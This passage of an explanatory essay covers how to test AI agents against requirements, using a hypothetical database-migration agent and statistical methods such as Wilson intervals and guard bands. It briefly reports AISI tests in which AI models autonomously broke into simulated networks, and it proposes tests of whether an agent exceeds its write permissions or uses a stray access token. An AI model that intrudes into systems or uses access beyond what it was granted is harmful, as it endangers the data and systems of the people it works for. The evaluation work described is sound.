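AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. The router error mainly affects how the claim should be worded, because it let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first taking over the outer computers. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI describes this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". AISI's next version will test starts outside and inside the network separately, with a separate claim for each.

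AISI tested the models without a human steering them. Human steering, better scaffolding or a bigger budget might have improved their results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute treats its findings as a minimum and thinks the models' real capabilities are probably greater. According to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026), AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed the test, might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different setup. An evaluation record should therefore state that GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve this range under these conditions, not that it was unable to.

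The same applies to more routine tests. If a technician restarted the migration agent in some of its nine successful recoveries, the record shows only that the agent can recover with a technician present. The company would then need one there on the night of the migration.

### Who should set the requirements

The company that will suffer if the agent fails has the best reason to set demanding requirements. A vendor usually knows more about testing agents, but it also knows roughly what its agent can pass. It is reasonable for the vendor to propose tests and for the company's staff to decide what the job needs and how much failure they can tolerate.

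Tomašev and colleagues point out that experienced people may assume too much about what a less experienced worker knows, and so leave things out of their instructions. They expect the same problem when people or agents delegate to AI. For example, a database administrator who has always checked the backup before deleting anything may not think to write that down. Someone from outside the team could help, because they would have to ask about steps the team considers obvious.

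Having another person write the tests doesn't guarantee independence. For one set of tests, Wang and colleagues used cases written by a contributor who had not worked on the software's rules, but the contributor's instructions included the names of the rules and the facts that would trigger them. For another set, a single AI derived and reviewed the expected outcomes. The researchers therefore don't present either set as an independent evaluation. A record should state who wrote the requirements and what they had already seen of the agent and its tests.

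The customer is rarely the right person to set a ceiling, because a dangerous capability can harm people who never bought the product. OpenAI defined its own Critical level, which is an obvious conflict of interest, but it published the definition, and AISI, which is independent of the company, ran a test relevant to it. Infobae reports that the results support the Critical rating OpenAI gave both models. That seems fair, since the models found new ways through a hardened network when given only an objective, although the network was simulated and the objective was narrow. Outside testing helps less when the threshold itself is too lenient, so somebody other than the developer needs a say in defining it.

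### Whether the tests represent the task

A sceptic could still object that no set of tests is the same as the real job. The testers knew about the errors in the 50 tests for corrupted rows, but the customer database may contain errors that nobody has thought of. If the testers made every corrupted row by cutting off a name, the company learns little from 46 passes about how the agent handles impossible dates or duplicate customers. More tests of the same kind would narrow the uncertainty bounds but would not address this problem.

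The objection is right about what a score can prove, and careful evaluators acknowledge this. The full version of Wang and colleagues' software let through none of 29 hazardous cases, but they describe this as agreement with their own specification and do not treat it as a probability of safety. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range called The Last Ones. AISI reported that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, but limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker can already access. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI said it could not be sure about well-defended networks, partly because its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

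A stand-in can be informative if people know how it differs from the real thing, and in which direction. Zero Energy had some of the defences that The Last Ones lacked, and two models still got through. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but he called it a significant step up and, as Engadget reports, recommended that organisations reassess their resilience. A partial test can be enough to justify precautions for a ceiling, but for a floor the company should worry most about any way the test was easier than the job.

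The migration company can narrow the gap by basing its corrupted rows on errors its staff have found in the old database, and by running the tests on a full-sized copy. Someone who knows the data can also check the test cases for missing kinds of error. The record should include how the testers chose the cases and any known differences from the live system. If the agent later misses a duplicate customer, the auditor can check whether the tests included any duplicates.

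## Match results for each dimension

A match result is the outcome of comparing the evidence about an agent with the requirement on one dimension. It can be "met", "not met", or "undetermined", which means the evidence doesn't settle the question. The migration company needs four match results. For now they are based on point estimates, which are the observed success rates with no allowance for uncertainty.

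| Dimension | Required | Observed | Margin | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing migration scripts | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.06 | Met |
| Detecting corrupted rows | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 | Met |
| Recovering from a failed run | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Met |
| Staying within write permissions | 0.95 | none | unknown | Undetermined |

The record should store the four results separately rather than combine them into one score. The plain average of the three tested dimensions is 0.927, and a score that counts only shortfalls is 1.0, the highest possible, because no tested dimension falls below its requirement. An auditor could not learn from either number that nobody tested write permissions, or work back from it to the four results. Anyone who needs a total can calculate it from the stored results.

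### Subtracting ability from requirement

The simplest way to get a match result is to subtract one rating from another. Mandischer, Füller and colleagues (2025), in *Conjugated Capabilities*, do this with IMBA, a German scheme for matching people with disabilities to jobs. IMBA has 70 main capabilities, such as hand and finger movement, and 106 more detailed ones. For each capability, assessors rate the person's ability and the job's requirement on the same seven-step scale. The capability delta is the requirement minus the ability, so a positive delta is a deficit and a negative one is a reserve. Many people would expect the opposite, so a record that stores deltas should state which sign means a deficit.

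Suppose a packing job requires level 4 for reaching forward and level 2 for bending the trunk, and a worker has levels 3 and 4. The deltas are +1 and −2. Their sum is −1, which looks like a reserve, but the worker still can't reach far enough. Mandischer and colleagues avoid this by adding up only the deficits:

total deficit = sum of max(requirement − ability, 0)

The worker can do the job as it stands if the total deficit is zero. Here it is 1.

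The migration agent's deltas are −0.06, −0.02 and −0.10, so its total deficit is zero on the dimensions the company tested. Write permissions have no delta, and the formula does not cover missing deltas.

Unlike a bare "met", a delta shows how far an agent is from its requirement. Deltas can still mislead when the number of tests differs between dimensions. Recovery has the largest margin, at 0.10, but two more failures in its ten tests would have put it below the required 0.80. Two more failures would also have put the corrupted rows result below its requirement, whereas script writing could have had six more and still met its own.

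### Demand and ability profiles

Subtraction works only if the task and the agent have levels on the same scale. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 such scales for language models, along with a test collection that uses them, called ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels). Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover knowledge of fields such as the natural sciences, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes to answer. Level 0 means a question doesn't call on the ability at all, and the top level is 5 or above.

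The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 test items from 20 benchmarks on every scale, using rubrics with examples for each level. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people on a sample of items. An item's ratings form its demand profile, and a model's levels on the same scales form its ability profile.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the comparison with four scales, on which a model has abilities (1,2,4,2) and an item has demands (0,4,1,0). The model exceeds the first, third and fourth demands but falls two levels short on the second, so they predict that it will fail. Comparing the averages would lead to the opposite prediction, since the model's average ability is 2.25 and the item's average demand is 1.25.

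They read each ability off a curve of success rates:

1. Choose a scale, such as knowledge of the natural sciences, and a level on it.
2. Select the items at that level that have no higher demand on any other scale. This makes it more likely that the chosen demand is what makes them hard.
3. Calculate the share of these items that the model gets right.
4. Repeat this for the other levels and fit a falling S-shaped curve.
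5. Take the level at which the curve crosses 50 percent as the model's ability.

Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, has an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences and got 62 percent of the selected items right. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the level 5 items 500 times would push that percentage below 40 but leave the ability at 4.3. The company's success rates also depend on how hard the test cases are, so its 0.92 for corrupted rows would probably fall if the testers added harder cases, even if the agent had not changed.

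In an ADeLe profile, a model whose ability equals a task's demand succeeds about half the time. This 50 percent threshold is a convention from psychological testing, and it is far too low for a task such as moving a customer database. For a success rate of 0.90, the demand has to be below the ability by a margin that depends on how steeply the model's success rate falls as demand rises. Anyone who turns an ADeLe profile into a match result needs to include that margin.

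### How well the profiles predict success

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models, from the old Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. To predict individual results, they trained a small statistical program, called an assessor, for each model instead of simply subtracting demands from abilities. They trained it on the 18 demand ratings and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two assessors that work from the question's text, one a fine-tuned language model and the other based on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers.

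The measure is AUROC, the chance that an assessor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
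| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings performed best on the tasks where success is hardest to predict. Even so, an AUROC of 0.75 means the assessor ranks a success and a failure in the wrong order about one time in four. For o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Such predictions could help the company choose what to test, but they are too weak to justify a "met" for an agent that might damage a live database.

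*Nature* published the study under the same title in 2026. In the supplement, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) add tests with other annotating models and other sets of scales. They also object to a common kind of radar chart that labels its axes as capabilities but plots average accuracy on a few benchmarks. In their view, a score counts as a capability only if it accounts for the difficulty of the items. By that standard, the migration company has measured performance on its own tests, and the agent's score of 0.96 for scripts doesn't show that it is better at scripts than at finding corrupted rows.

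ADeLe's results come from text questions put to language models. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of the benchmarks involve agent-like work, such as adapting to a changing situation, and that the collection has few items hard enough for the best models. In 2025, those models already answered a good share of the level 5 items correctly.

The closest work to an extension for agents is *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026). Prunty, Tešić and colleagues profiled six models from Google and OpenAI and asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most in their work. The profiles describe models answering benchmark questions without the scaffold and tools an agent would have. A company could use them to shortlist models for a migration agent, but would still have to test the agent it built.

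### Checks with three outcomes

Subtraction needs a number for every dimension, but the rule Wang and colleagues use can handle missing facts. They compare an agent with a request field by field to produce a CapabilityMatchResult, which sorts any problems into two lists. Confirmed violations are cases where reliable evidence shows that the agent doesn't fit the request, for example because it has the wrong version of a tool. Required unknowns are facts that the decision depends on but that nobody has established.

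| Confirmed violations | Required unknowns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One or more | Any number | Not met |
| None | One or more | Undetermined |
| None | None, with every mandatory check accounted for | Met |

Without the extra condition in the last row, an agent that nobody had checked would match every request, because both lists would be empty. Under the rule, a mandatory check that never took place counts as an unknown, so the list of mandatory checks has to exist before the evaluation.

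The migration company can apply the rule to the job as a whole. The point estimates show no confirmed violations, but write permissions are a required dimension and their result is unknown, so the overall result is undetermined. Wang and colleagues would not let the agent start work with an undetermined result.

Suppose the agent had recovered from only seven of the ten failed runs. The overall result would be "not met", and write permissions would still be listed as unknown. Without that listing, the company might fix the recovery problem and believe it had finished. No score on the other dimensions can make up for either problem.

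Wang and colleagues also distinguish between whether the evidence covers the whole requirement and whether it shows success. In one of their fluid-flow simulations, the evidence was complete, but the design failed. Conversely, if an agent passes tests that contain only cut-off names, its result for corrupted rows in general is still undetermined.

An auditor needs more than the label. One component of the researchers' own software reported a match for a bracket even though the data already contained a negative finding about an interface. The researchers propose storing the two lists, the mandatory conditions and references to the underlying facts, so that someone else can recompute the result. In the company's record, the entry for recovery would contain the required 0.80, the 9 passes in 10 and the rule used to derive "met" from them.

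Software that monitors running programs already distinguishes satisfied, violated and inconclusive conditions, so Wang and colleagues don't present the three outcomes as a new logic. Their prototype tested capability mismatches only on a fixed set of cases. The rule also doesn't specify how many failed tests confirm a violation, which is a statistical question.

### The case for a single score

A single score is convenient when there are many candidates. A company choosing among forty agents can't easily compare 160 match results by eye, and a scheduling program that sends each job to one of several agents needs a way to rank them. Managers may also want a number they can track across versions.

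ABI-Core's *Capability Matching* documents a tool built for this purpose. The tool is at an early stage and its developers have not yet connected it to working agents. It rates models from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions, including planning and tool use, and calculates:

score = 1 − [sum of weight × max(0, required − provided)] ÷ [sum of weights]

Like the total deficit in IMBA, this formula ignores any surplus. The developers chose this because a user should look for a model that covers the task, which may not be the biggest one. They leave speed and cost out of the formula and filter on them later, so that speed can't make up for an inability to write code.

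The four ways of combining results below treat the migration agent quite differently, especially once something goes wrong. The shortfall score uses equal weights.

| Single score | Three tested dimensions | If recovery were 7 of 10 | With permissions counted as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.927 | 0.860 | 0.695 |
| Geometric mean | 0.926 | 0.852 | 0 |
| Lowest rate | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0 |
| Shortfalls only | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.763 |

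In the second column of scores, the agent fails a requirement, but its shortfall score is still 0.967. Someone who saw only that score would probably approve the agent. The lowest rate changes more, but it doesn't take the requirements into account. As tested, recovery has the lowest rate, at 0.90, but corrupted rows is the dimension closest to its requirement.

Totals also hide differences between real models. In the profiles by Prunty and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro averages 3.70 over eight dimensions and Gemini 3 Flash averages 3.38. The gap looks modest, but the models score 4.25 and 2.37 on planning actions and simulating their effects, which is the more relevant comparison for anyone who needs a planner.

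Single scores can still rank the agents that pass the mandatory requirements, as long as the company first sets aside those with undetermined results. But a shortfall score can't separate two agents that meet every requirement, since both get 1.0, so the company would have to rank them on something else, such as cost. ABI-Core returns the gap on each dimension along with the score. Prunty and colleagues describe their suitability score as a way to find promising candidates for a pilot, and state that it doesn't test whether a model reaches the level a task demands.

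If a company does store a total, it should also store the formula, the weights and the list of dimensions included.

### When one strength can replace another

A strict rule for each dimension can be too harsh. A worker who can't reach an object on a table may be able to lean forward and pick it up. Mandischer and colleagues call reaching and leaning conjugated capabilities, because effort can shift from one to the other. An employer who looked only at the separate deltas might give a robot work that the person could have done.

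Compensation comes from changing how the job is done, though, not from combining the scores. When the worker leans forward, the task requires less reach and more bending, and the assessor has to check whether the worker can bend that far. Similarly, if the migration company's agent were bad at recovering from failed runs, the company could move the database in small batches, so that a failure would affect only one batch. Recovery would then matter less, but the scripts would have to keep track of the batches, and the 96 passes on scripts that move everything at once might not count towards this new requirement. Good scripts can't make up for changing somebody else's table, however the company divides the work.

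Prunty and colleagues include a setting in their formulas that ranges from full compensation, where abilities are averaged, to a weakest-link rule, where the lowest ability determines the result. To choose the setting for their profiles, they simulated 20 artificial agents with known abilities and checked how well the method recovered them. They acknowledge that this can't show how far abilities compensate for one another in real tasks, because they used the same rule to generate and analyse the simulated answers. The setting for the profiles is therefore an assumption, as is their choice of the geometric mean as a midpoint for the suitability score.

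Using a surplus on one scale to offset a deficit on another also assumes that a level means the same on both. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with ADeLe, points out that ADeLe's levels were meant to reflect how many people could solve an item but had not been calibrated against the world's population, either within or across scales. The paper recalibrates them with results from human tests such as PISA, using a language model to extrapolate to the world population. Until scales are comparable in this way, a two-level surplus in knowledge can't be set against a two-level deficit in reasoning. Comparing a demand with an ability on the same scale avoids this problem.

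### Whether dimensions are independent

Dimensions with separate match results often overlap, so they may not measure separate abilities. Most pairs of demands in ADeLe have low or moderate correlations, though two exceed 0.8. Prunty and colleagues found that their items tended to demand several abilities at once, and merged 16 capabilities into eight because they couldn't tell the effects apart. In 476 IMBA profiles of rehabilitation patients, the average correlation between capabilities was 0.52. Mandischer and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that one capability can replace another. One illness may affect several capabilities, and therapists sometimes enter the same value for everything.

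Overlap between dimensions distorts an average by counting the same underlying strength more than once. It also makes failures harder to explain. For example, the migration agent may fail a recovery test because it misjudges the state of the database, or because it writes a faulty script to resume the run. The record should therefore show where the agent went wrong, to make clear which ability needs work.

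Overlap also affects the chance that the whole job succeeds. If a migration needs script writing, row detection and recovery once each, and failures are independent, the observed success rates give the agent a probability of 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.90, or about 0.79, of getting through all three. The probability is 0.78 if the failures never coincide and 0.90 if they coincide as much as possible. An agent that only just met the three requirements would have a probability of about 0.65 with independent failures.

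An agent can meet every requirement and still be unreliable on the job, which is a weakness of relying on separate results. A single score doesn't solve the problem, because the average of 0.927 is higher than any of these probabilities. The remedy is to add a dimension for complete migrations, with its own requirement and tests.

### Dimensions where more is not better

All the methods so far assume that a higher value is at least as good as a lower one. That is reasonable for abilities, but an agent can also fail because it has too much or too little of a tendency. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so an overcautious agent and a reckless one would both miss the best option.

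The formula for tendencies gives the highest chance of success within an ideal band and a lower chance on either side. It multiplies two S-shaped curves, one rising at the band's lower limit and one falling at its upper limit, and scales the result so that the chance of success is 100% in the middle of the band and about 50% at the limits. If the upper limit moves to infinity, the formula becomes the usual one for abilities. In experiments with six model families and four tendencies, including risk aversion, tendencies and abilities together predicted results better than either did alone.

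A migration agent needs such a band for caution, because one that ignores warnings may corrupt data and one that stops at every warning will never finish. A minimum alone is also not enough for detecting corrupted rows if all 50 tests contain one, because an agent that flagged every row would pass them all. The company can set a minimum rate for finding corrupted rows and a maximum rate for flagging sound ones, and store a match result for each.

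### Recording what nobody tested

A record can easily fail to show that a dimension was untested, because software usually needs a number in every field. The migration agent has not been tested on write permissions, which are one of the requirements. Leaving that dimension out gives the agent a shortfall score of 1.0, as if the requirement didn't exist, and entering zero gives 0.763, as if the agent had failed every test.

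A default value may be worse, because it looks like a measurement. ABI-Core ships with rough estimates for each model so that matching works immediately. It labels them as estimates with zero samples, but the score doesn't carry that label. In the statistical method of Prunty and colleagues, every ability starts at an assumed value of 3.0. An ability that no item tested would keep that value, which is higher than their six models' average on three of the eight dimensions. The range around the estimate would be wide, but a reader who didn't check it would miss the lack of data.

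Dimensions can also be dropped before testing begins. Prunty and colleagues started with 18 capabilities and dropped two because their two annotating models couldn't agree on how much of each an item demanded. One of these was attention and inhibitory control, which includes holding back from an action and is probably relevant to staying within write permissions. Dropping it was reasonable for their study, but anyone using the resulting scores to choose a database agent would need to know that it was left out.

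The record should therefore keep every dimension on the list and give a reason whenever there is no clear result:

- Not required: the job doesn't depend on this dimension, and the record names the person who decided so.
- Not tested: the requirement applies, but nobody ran a test.
- Unusable: somebody ran tests, but the results can't be interpreted, for instance because a log is missing.
- Inconclusive: the results are usable but don't settle whether the agent meets the requirement.

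Only the first reason removes the dimension from the match. For the other three, the match result is undetermined, and the reason shows what to do next. For write permissions, the company could run the missing tests. It could also restrict the agent's account, which would reduce the risk but wouldn't replace the tests. If the head of data goes ahead without a test, the match result stays undetermined, and the decision record should include the head of data's name and reason for accepting the gap.

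## Uncertainty bounds and decision rules

The migration agent passed 9 of its 10 recovery tests, but an agent that recovers only 70 percent of the time would pass at least 9 in about 15 percent of such ten-test sets. The observed rate of 0.90 therefore does not by itself show that the agent meets the required 0.80. Once the company allows for uncertainty, two of its three "met" results become undetermined.

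### The Wilson interval

A good standard choice for a success rate is the Wilson interval, published by Edwin Wilson in 1927. It contains every true rate r that is compatible with the observed rate p from n tests:

|p − r| ≤ z × √(r(1 − r) ÷ n)

The value of z depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95 percent. Solving for r gives the two bounds:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

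For corrupted rows, p is 0.92 and n is 50. The interval is centered at 0.890 and extends 0.078 on either side, from 0.812 to 0.968.

The company set a decision rule before the tests. A requirement is met if the lower bound is at or above it, not met if the upper bound is below it, and undetermined otherwise.

| Dimension | Tests passed | 95% interval | Required | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
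| Writing migration scripts | 96 of 100 | 0.902 to 0.984 | 0.90 | Met |
| Detecting corrupted rows | 46 of 50 | 0.812 to 0.968 | 0.90 | Undetermined |
| Recovering from a failed run | 9 of 10 | 0.596 to 0.982 | 0.80 | Undetermined |
| Staying within write permissions | not tested | none | 0.95 | Undetermined |

Script writing barely meets its requirement. With 95 passes, the lower bound would be 0.888 and the result would be undetermined, although the point estimate would still be well above 0.90. The rule also requires strong evidence to reject an agent. With seven recoveries in ten attempts, the point estimate would fall below the requirement, but the result would be undetermined because the interval's upper bound would be 0.892.

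Many evaluators use a simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. For the recovery tests, the formula gives an upper bound of 1.086, which is impossible for a success rate. If the agent had passed all ten, the interval would have zero width, even though ten tests can't establish the success rate exactly.

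Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true success rates. With 100 questions, the textbook 95 percent interval contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results, also missed the true rate too often. The Wilson interval performed well even with very few questions. The Clopper-Pearson, or exact, interval guarantees at least the stated coverage but tends to be wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the textbook formula works for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but argue that it is hard to tell in advance how many are enough and that the better methods are just as easy to use.

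### How many tests a requirement needs

The Wilson condition also shows how many tests it takes to establish a requirement r if the observed rate is p:

n ≥ z² × r(1 − r) ÷ (p − r)²

With an observed rate of 0.92, it takes about 865 tests to establish a true rate of at least 0.90, because the margin is only 0.02. If the agent improved to 0.94, about 217 tests would be enough, so improving the agent may take less work than testing it more. The margin for recovery is wider, so about 62 tests with an observed rate of 0.90 would establish a true rate of at least 0.80.

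A perfect score on a few tests is weak evidence of a high recovery rate. Even if the agent recovered in all ten tests, the lower bound would be 0.722, so the company could not have established 0.80 with ten tests. With a perfect score, it would need at least 16 tests to establish 0.80, 35 to establish 0.90, and 73 to establish 0.95, the requirement for write permissions. The company should calculate how many tests it needs before it pays for any.

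### What to store beside a bound

Uncertainty bounds mean little without an explanation of how they were calculated. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* includes a sample confidence record for an agent that summarises incidents. In the sample, the agent's capability has a value of 0.93, with no bounds. This value and seven others, for factors such as data quality and policy, are combined into an overall confidence of 0.91, with a range from 0.87 to 0.94.

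The evidence listed for the capability value is 30 days of the provider's history, with no number of tasks. If 0.93 means 13 successes in 14 tasks, the 95 percent Wilson interval is 0.685 to 0.987. If it means 930 in 1,000, the interval is 0.912 to 0.944. The overall range is also ambiguous, because the sample shows how the eight values were averaged but not how the range was calculated or at what confidence level. For a plain success rate, a range of 0.87 to 0.94 could come from about 260 tests at 95 percent confidence or about 67 tests at 68 percent confidence. But the overall value averages eight different kinds of confidence, so it may not correspond to any number of tests.

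The ambiguity affects the decision because the instructions for the same job require a confidence of 0.90, which the overall value exceeds but the lower bound does not. The sample decision is to proceed with a warning. It cites weak evidence on the model and data but does not mention the lower bound. The figures are illustrative, and the AOS paper warns that a number such as 0.87 may reflect a measurement, a rule of thumb or a provider's own opinion. The paper asks for evidence, the evaluator's identity and a statement of uncertainty, but an auditor would need more than its sample contains.

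For corrupted rows, the company could store the following:

| Field | Entry | What an auditor could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The success rate on new rows with similar errors | Whether the claim goes beyond these 50 tests |
| Method | Wilson interval | Whether the bounds suit a small number of tests |
| Confidence level | 95 percent, two-sided | How often the method misses the true rate |
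| Tasks and runs | 50 tasks, one run each, 46 passes | Whether 50 results came from 50 tasks or from five |
| Sampling | How the testers chose the tasks, and which tasks share a source | Whether the tests are independent and representative |
| Grading | The grader's version and its known error rates | Whether a pass was really a success |
| Decision rule | The rule, with its date and owner | Whether somebody chose the rule to fit the result |
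| Stopping rule | 50 tests, fixed in advance | Whether testing stopped at a convenient moment |

A two-sided 95 percent interval leaves a risk of about 2.5 percent at each end, whereas a one-sided bound puts the whole 5 percent at one end. With a one-sided bound, 95 passes in 100 would have been enough for script writing.

The stopping rule matters because results fluctuate. If the company recalculated the interval after every new test and stopped as soon as the lower bound reached 0.90, an inadequate agent would have many chances to pass by luck, and its probability of passing would exceed 2.5 percent. The company can avoid this by fixing the number of tests in advance or by using a statistical method designed for repeated looks at the data.

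### Decision rules and guard bands

Testing laboratories have long had to decide whether an item meets a specification when the measurement is uncertain. ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory standard, defines a decision rule as one that describes how to account for measurement uncertainty when stating whether an item conforms. Unless the specification already contains a rule, the laboratory must agree on one with the customer beforehand and identify it in the report.

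JCGM 106, a 2012 guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, explains the main decision rules. Under simple acceptance, the laboratory compares the measured value directly with the limit. Under guarded acceptance, it sets a stricter limit, and the gap between the two limits is called the guard band. If a cable must hold at least 100 kg and the guard band is 3 kg, the laboratory accepts only cables that hold 103 kg or more in the test.

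The company's rule amounts to guarded acceptance, with a guard band of z × √(r(1 − r) ÷ n) above the requirement. The band is wider when there are fewer tests.

| Dimension | Required | Guard band | Lowest acceptable observed rate | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing migration scripts | 0.90 | 0.059 | 0.959 | 96 of 100 |
| Detecting corrupted rows | 0.90 | 0.083 | 0.983 | 50 of 50 |
| Recovering from a failed run | 0.80 | 0.248 | 1.048 | More than 10 of 10 |

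A guard band lowers the chance that the company accepts a bad agent (the "consumer's risk" in JCGM 106) and raises the chance that it fails to approve a good one (the "producer's risk"). The next table shows how an agent's chance of a "met" result for a requirement of 0.90 depends on its true success rate.

| True rate | Simple acceptance, 50 tests | Guarded, 50 tests | Guarded, 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
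| 0.85 | 22% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 62% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 0.96 | 99% | 13% | 63% |

Simple acceptance approves more than a fifth of agents whose true rate is 0.85. With 50 tests, the guarded rule almost never approves such agents, but it also approves only 13 percent of agents with a true rate of 0.96. Doubling the tests to 100 raises that approval rate to 63 percent and keeps false acceptance low, so more tests help both the company and the vendor.

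The rule can differ between dimensions. The company might choose simple acceptance for recovery, where a failure is easy to undo, and a wide guard band for write permissions. Either choice is defensible if the company makes it before the tests and records the reason. A vendor has an interest in simple acceptance, so an auditor should check who proposed the rule.

### When an agent never succeeds

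For a ceiling, the company needs an upper bound on the agent's success rate. Suppose the company leaves a stray access token for the agent in 20 tests, and the agent never gets into another database. An agent with a true success rate of r would fail 20 times in a row with probability (1 − r)^20. Setting this to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95 percent upper bound:

1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

Twenty failures are therefore compatible with a success rate of almost 14 percent under the exact one-sided method. The exact two-sided method gives 16.8 percent and the one-sided Wilson method gives 11.9 percent, which is another reason to store the method used.

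To bring the bound down to 0.05, the agent would have to fail 59 times without a success, and a bound of 0.01 would take 299 failures. Even a low success rate per attempt may be a concern if the agent can keep trying. At a rate of 0.139, it would have a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A ceiling should therefore be given with the number of attempts it covers.

### Several dimensions at once

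Each dimension has its own small risk of a false "met". Statisticians often correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each dimension. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of comparisons.

The company doesn't need a correction for multiple comparisons to limit false acceptance, because it requires the agent to pass on all four dimensions. An agent that is inadequate on at least one dimension can be accepted only if it passes that dimension by chance, and the probability of that is at most about 2.5 percent. Requiring it to pass the other three can only lower the risk. A Bonferroni correction would reduce the lower bound for script writing to 0.878 and turn the company's only "met" into another undetermined result.

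Requiring an agent to pass every dimension makes it harder for a good agent to get approval. For example, an agent might have a true rate of 0.96 on each of four dimensions, with 100 tests and a requirement of 0.90 for each. If the results were independent, it would pass all four only about 16 percent of the time. The remedy is to run more tests on each dimension, because loosening the confidence level would bring back the risk of accepting a bad agent.

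A correction for multiple comparisons is necessary when any one of several results could lead to a claim. If a vendor tests an agent on 20 dimensions and advertises whichever ones it passes, the chance of at least one false claim could be as high as 40 percent with independent tests. The same problem arises when a company tests 40 agents and accepts any that pass. If all 40 are inadequate and each has a 2.5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. The company can apply a correction or use fresh tasks to retest any agent that passed. It also needs a correction if it wants to state with 95 percent confidence that all its intervals contain their true rates.

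### Repeated runs of the same task

An agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, using three models in two scaffolds. The score from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which pass they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove most of the randomness in a model's word choice.

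Small improvements are therefore hard to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of the same benchmark in which detecting a 2-point gain took about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain took about 36. A company that compares two versions of its migration agent using one run of each could easily mistake random variation for an improvement.

Results on individual tasks can vary much more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, reports three very different outcomes when Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled the same staff grievance three times. On an expenses task, an Opus model and a Qwen model both had a best score of 0.80, but Qwen did not reach it reliably. A third model, Doubao, scored 0.10 every time, which suggests a fixed weakness. Small differences can grow in long tasks because an early choice affects everything that follows.

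More runs can't replace more tasks, though. Suppose the company interrupts its agent with the same ten faults, ten times each, and the agent recovers in 90 of the 100 runs. Treating these as 100 independent tests would give an interval from 0.826 to 0.945, which meets the requirement of 0.80. But the agent may always recover from nine of the faults and never from the tenth. In that case the extra runs add no information about new faults, and the interval for those is still 0.596 to 0.982.

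*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the success rate on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, the success rate on the wider set of similar questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. The company needs to know generalized accuracy, because the live database will not contain exactly the same errors as the company's tests.

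The report recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which jointly estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. The mixed models often gave narrower intervals than simple averages when applied to 22 language models on three benchmarks, but they require more assumptions about the data. They also separate variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. The language models averaged about 83 percent on both a set of table problems and a set of logic problems, but were more consistent between attempts on the table problems. The migration company has only one agent and ten recovery tests, which is too little data for much of this analysis, but it can still run each task several times and store the results by task.

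The company should choose which statistic to calculate from repeated runs based on the requirement. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting both the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) and the chance that all k succeed (pass^k). Pass@k suits a ceiling, since an intruder needs to get in only once, while pass^k suits a floor if the agent has to succeed every time.

### Tasks that share a source

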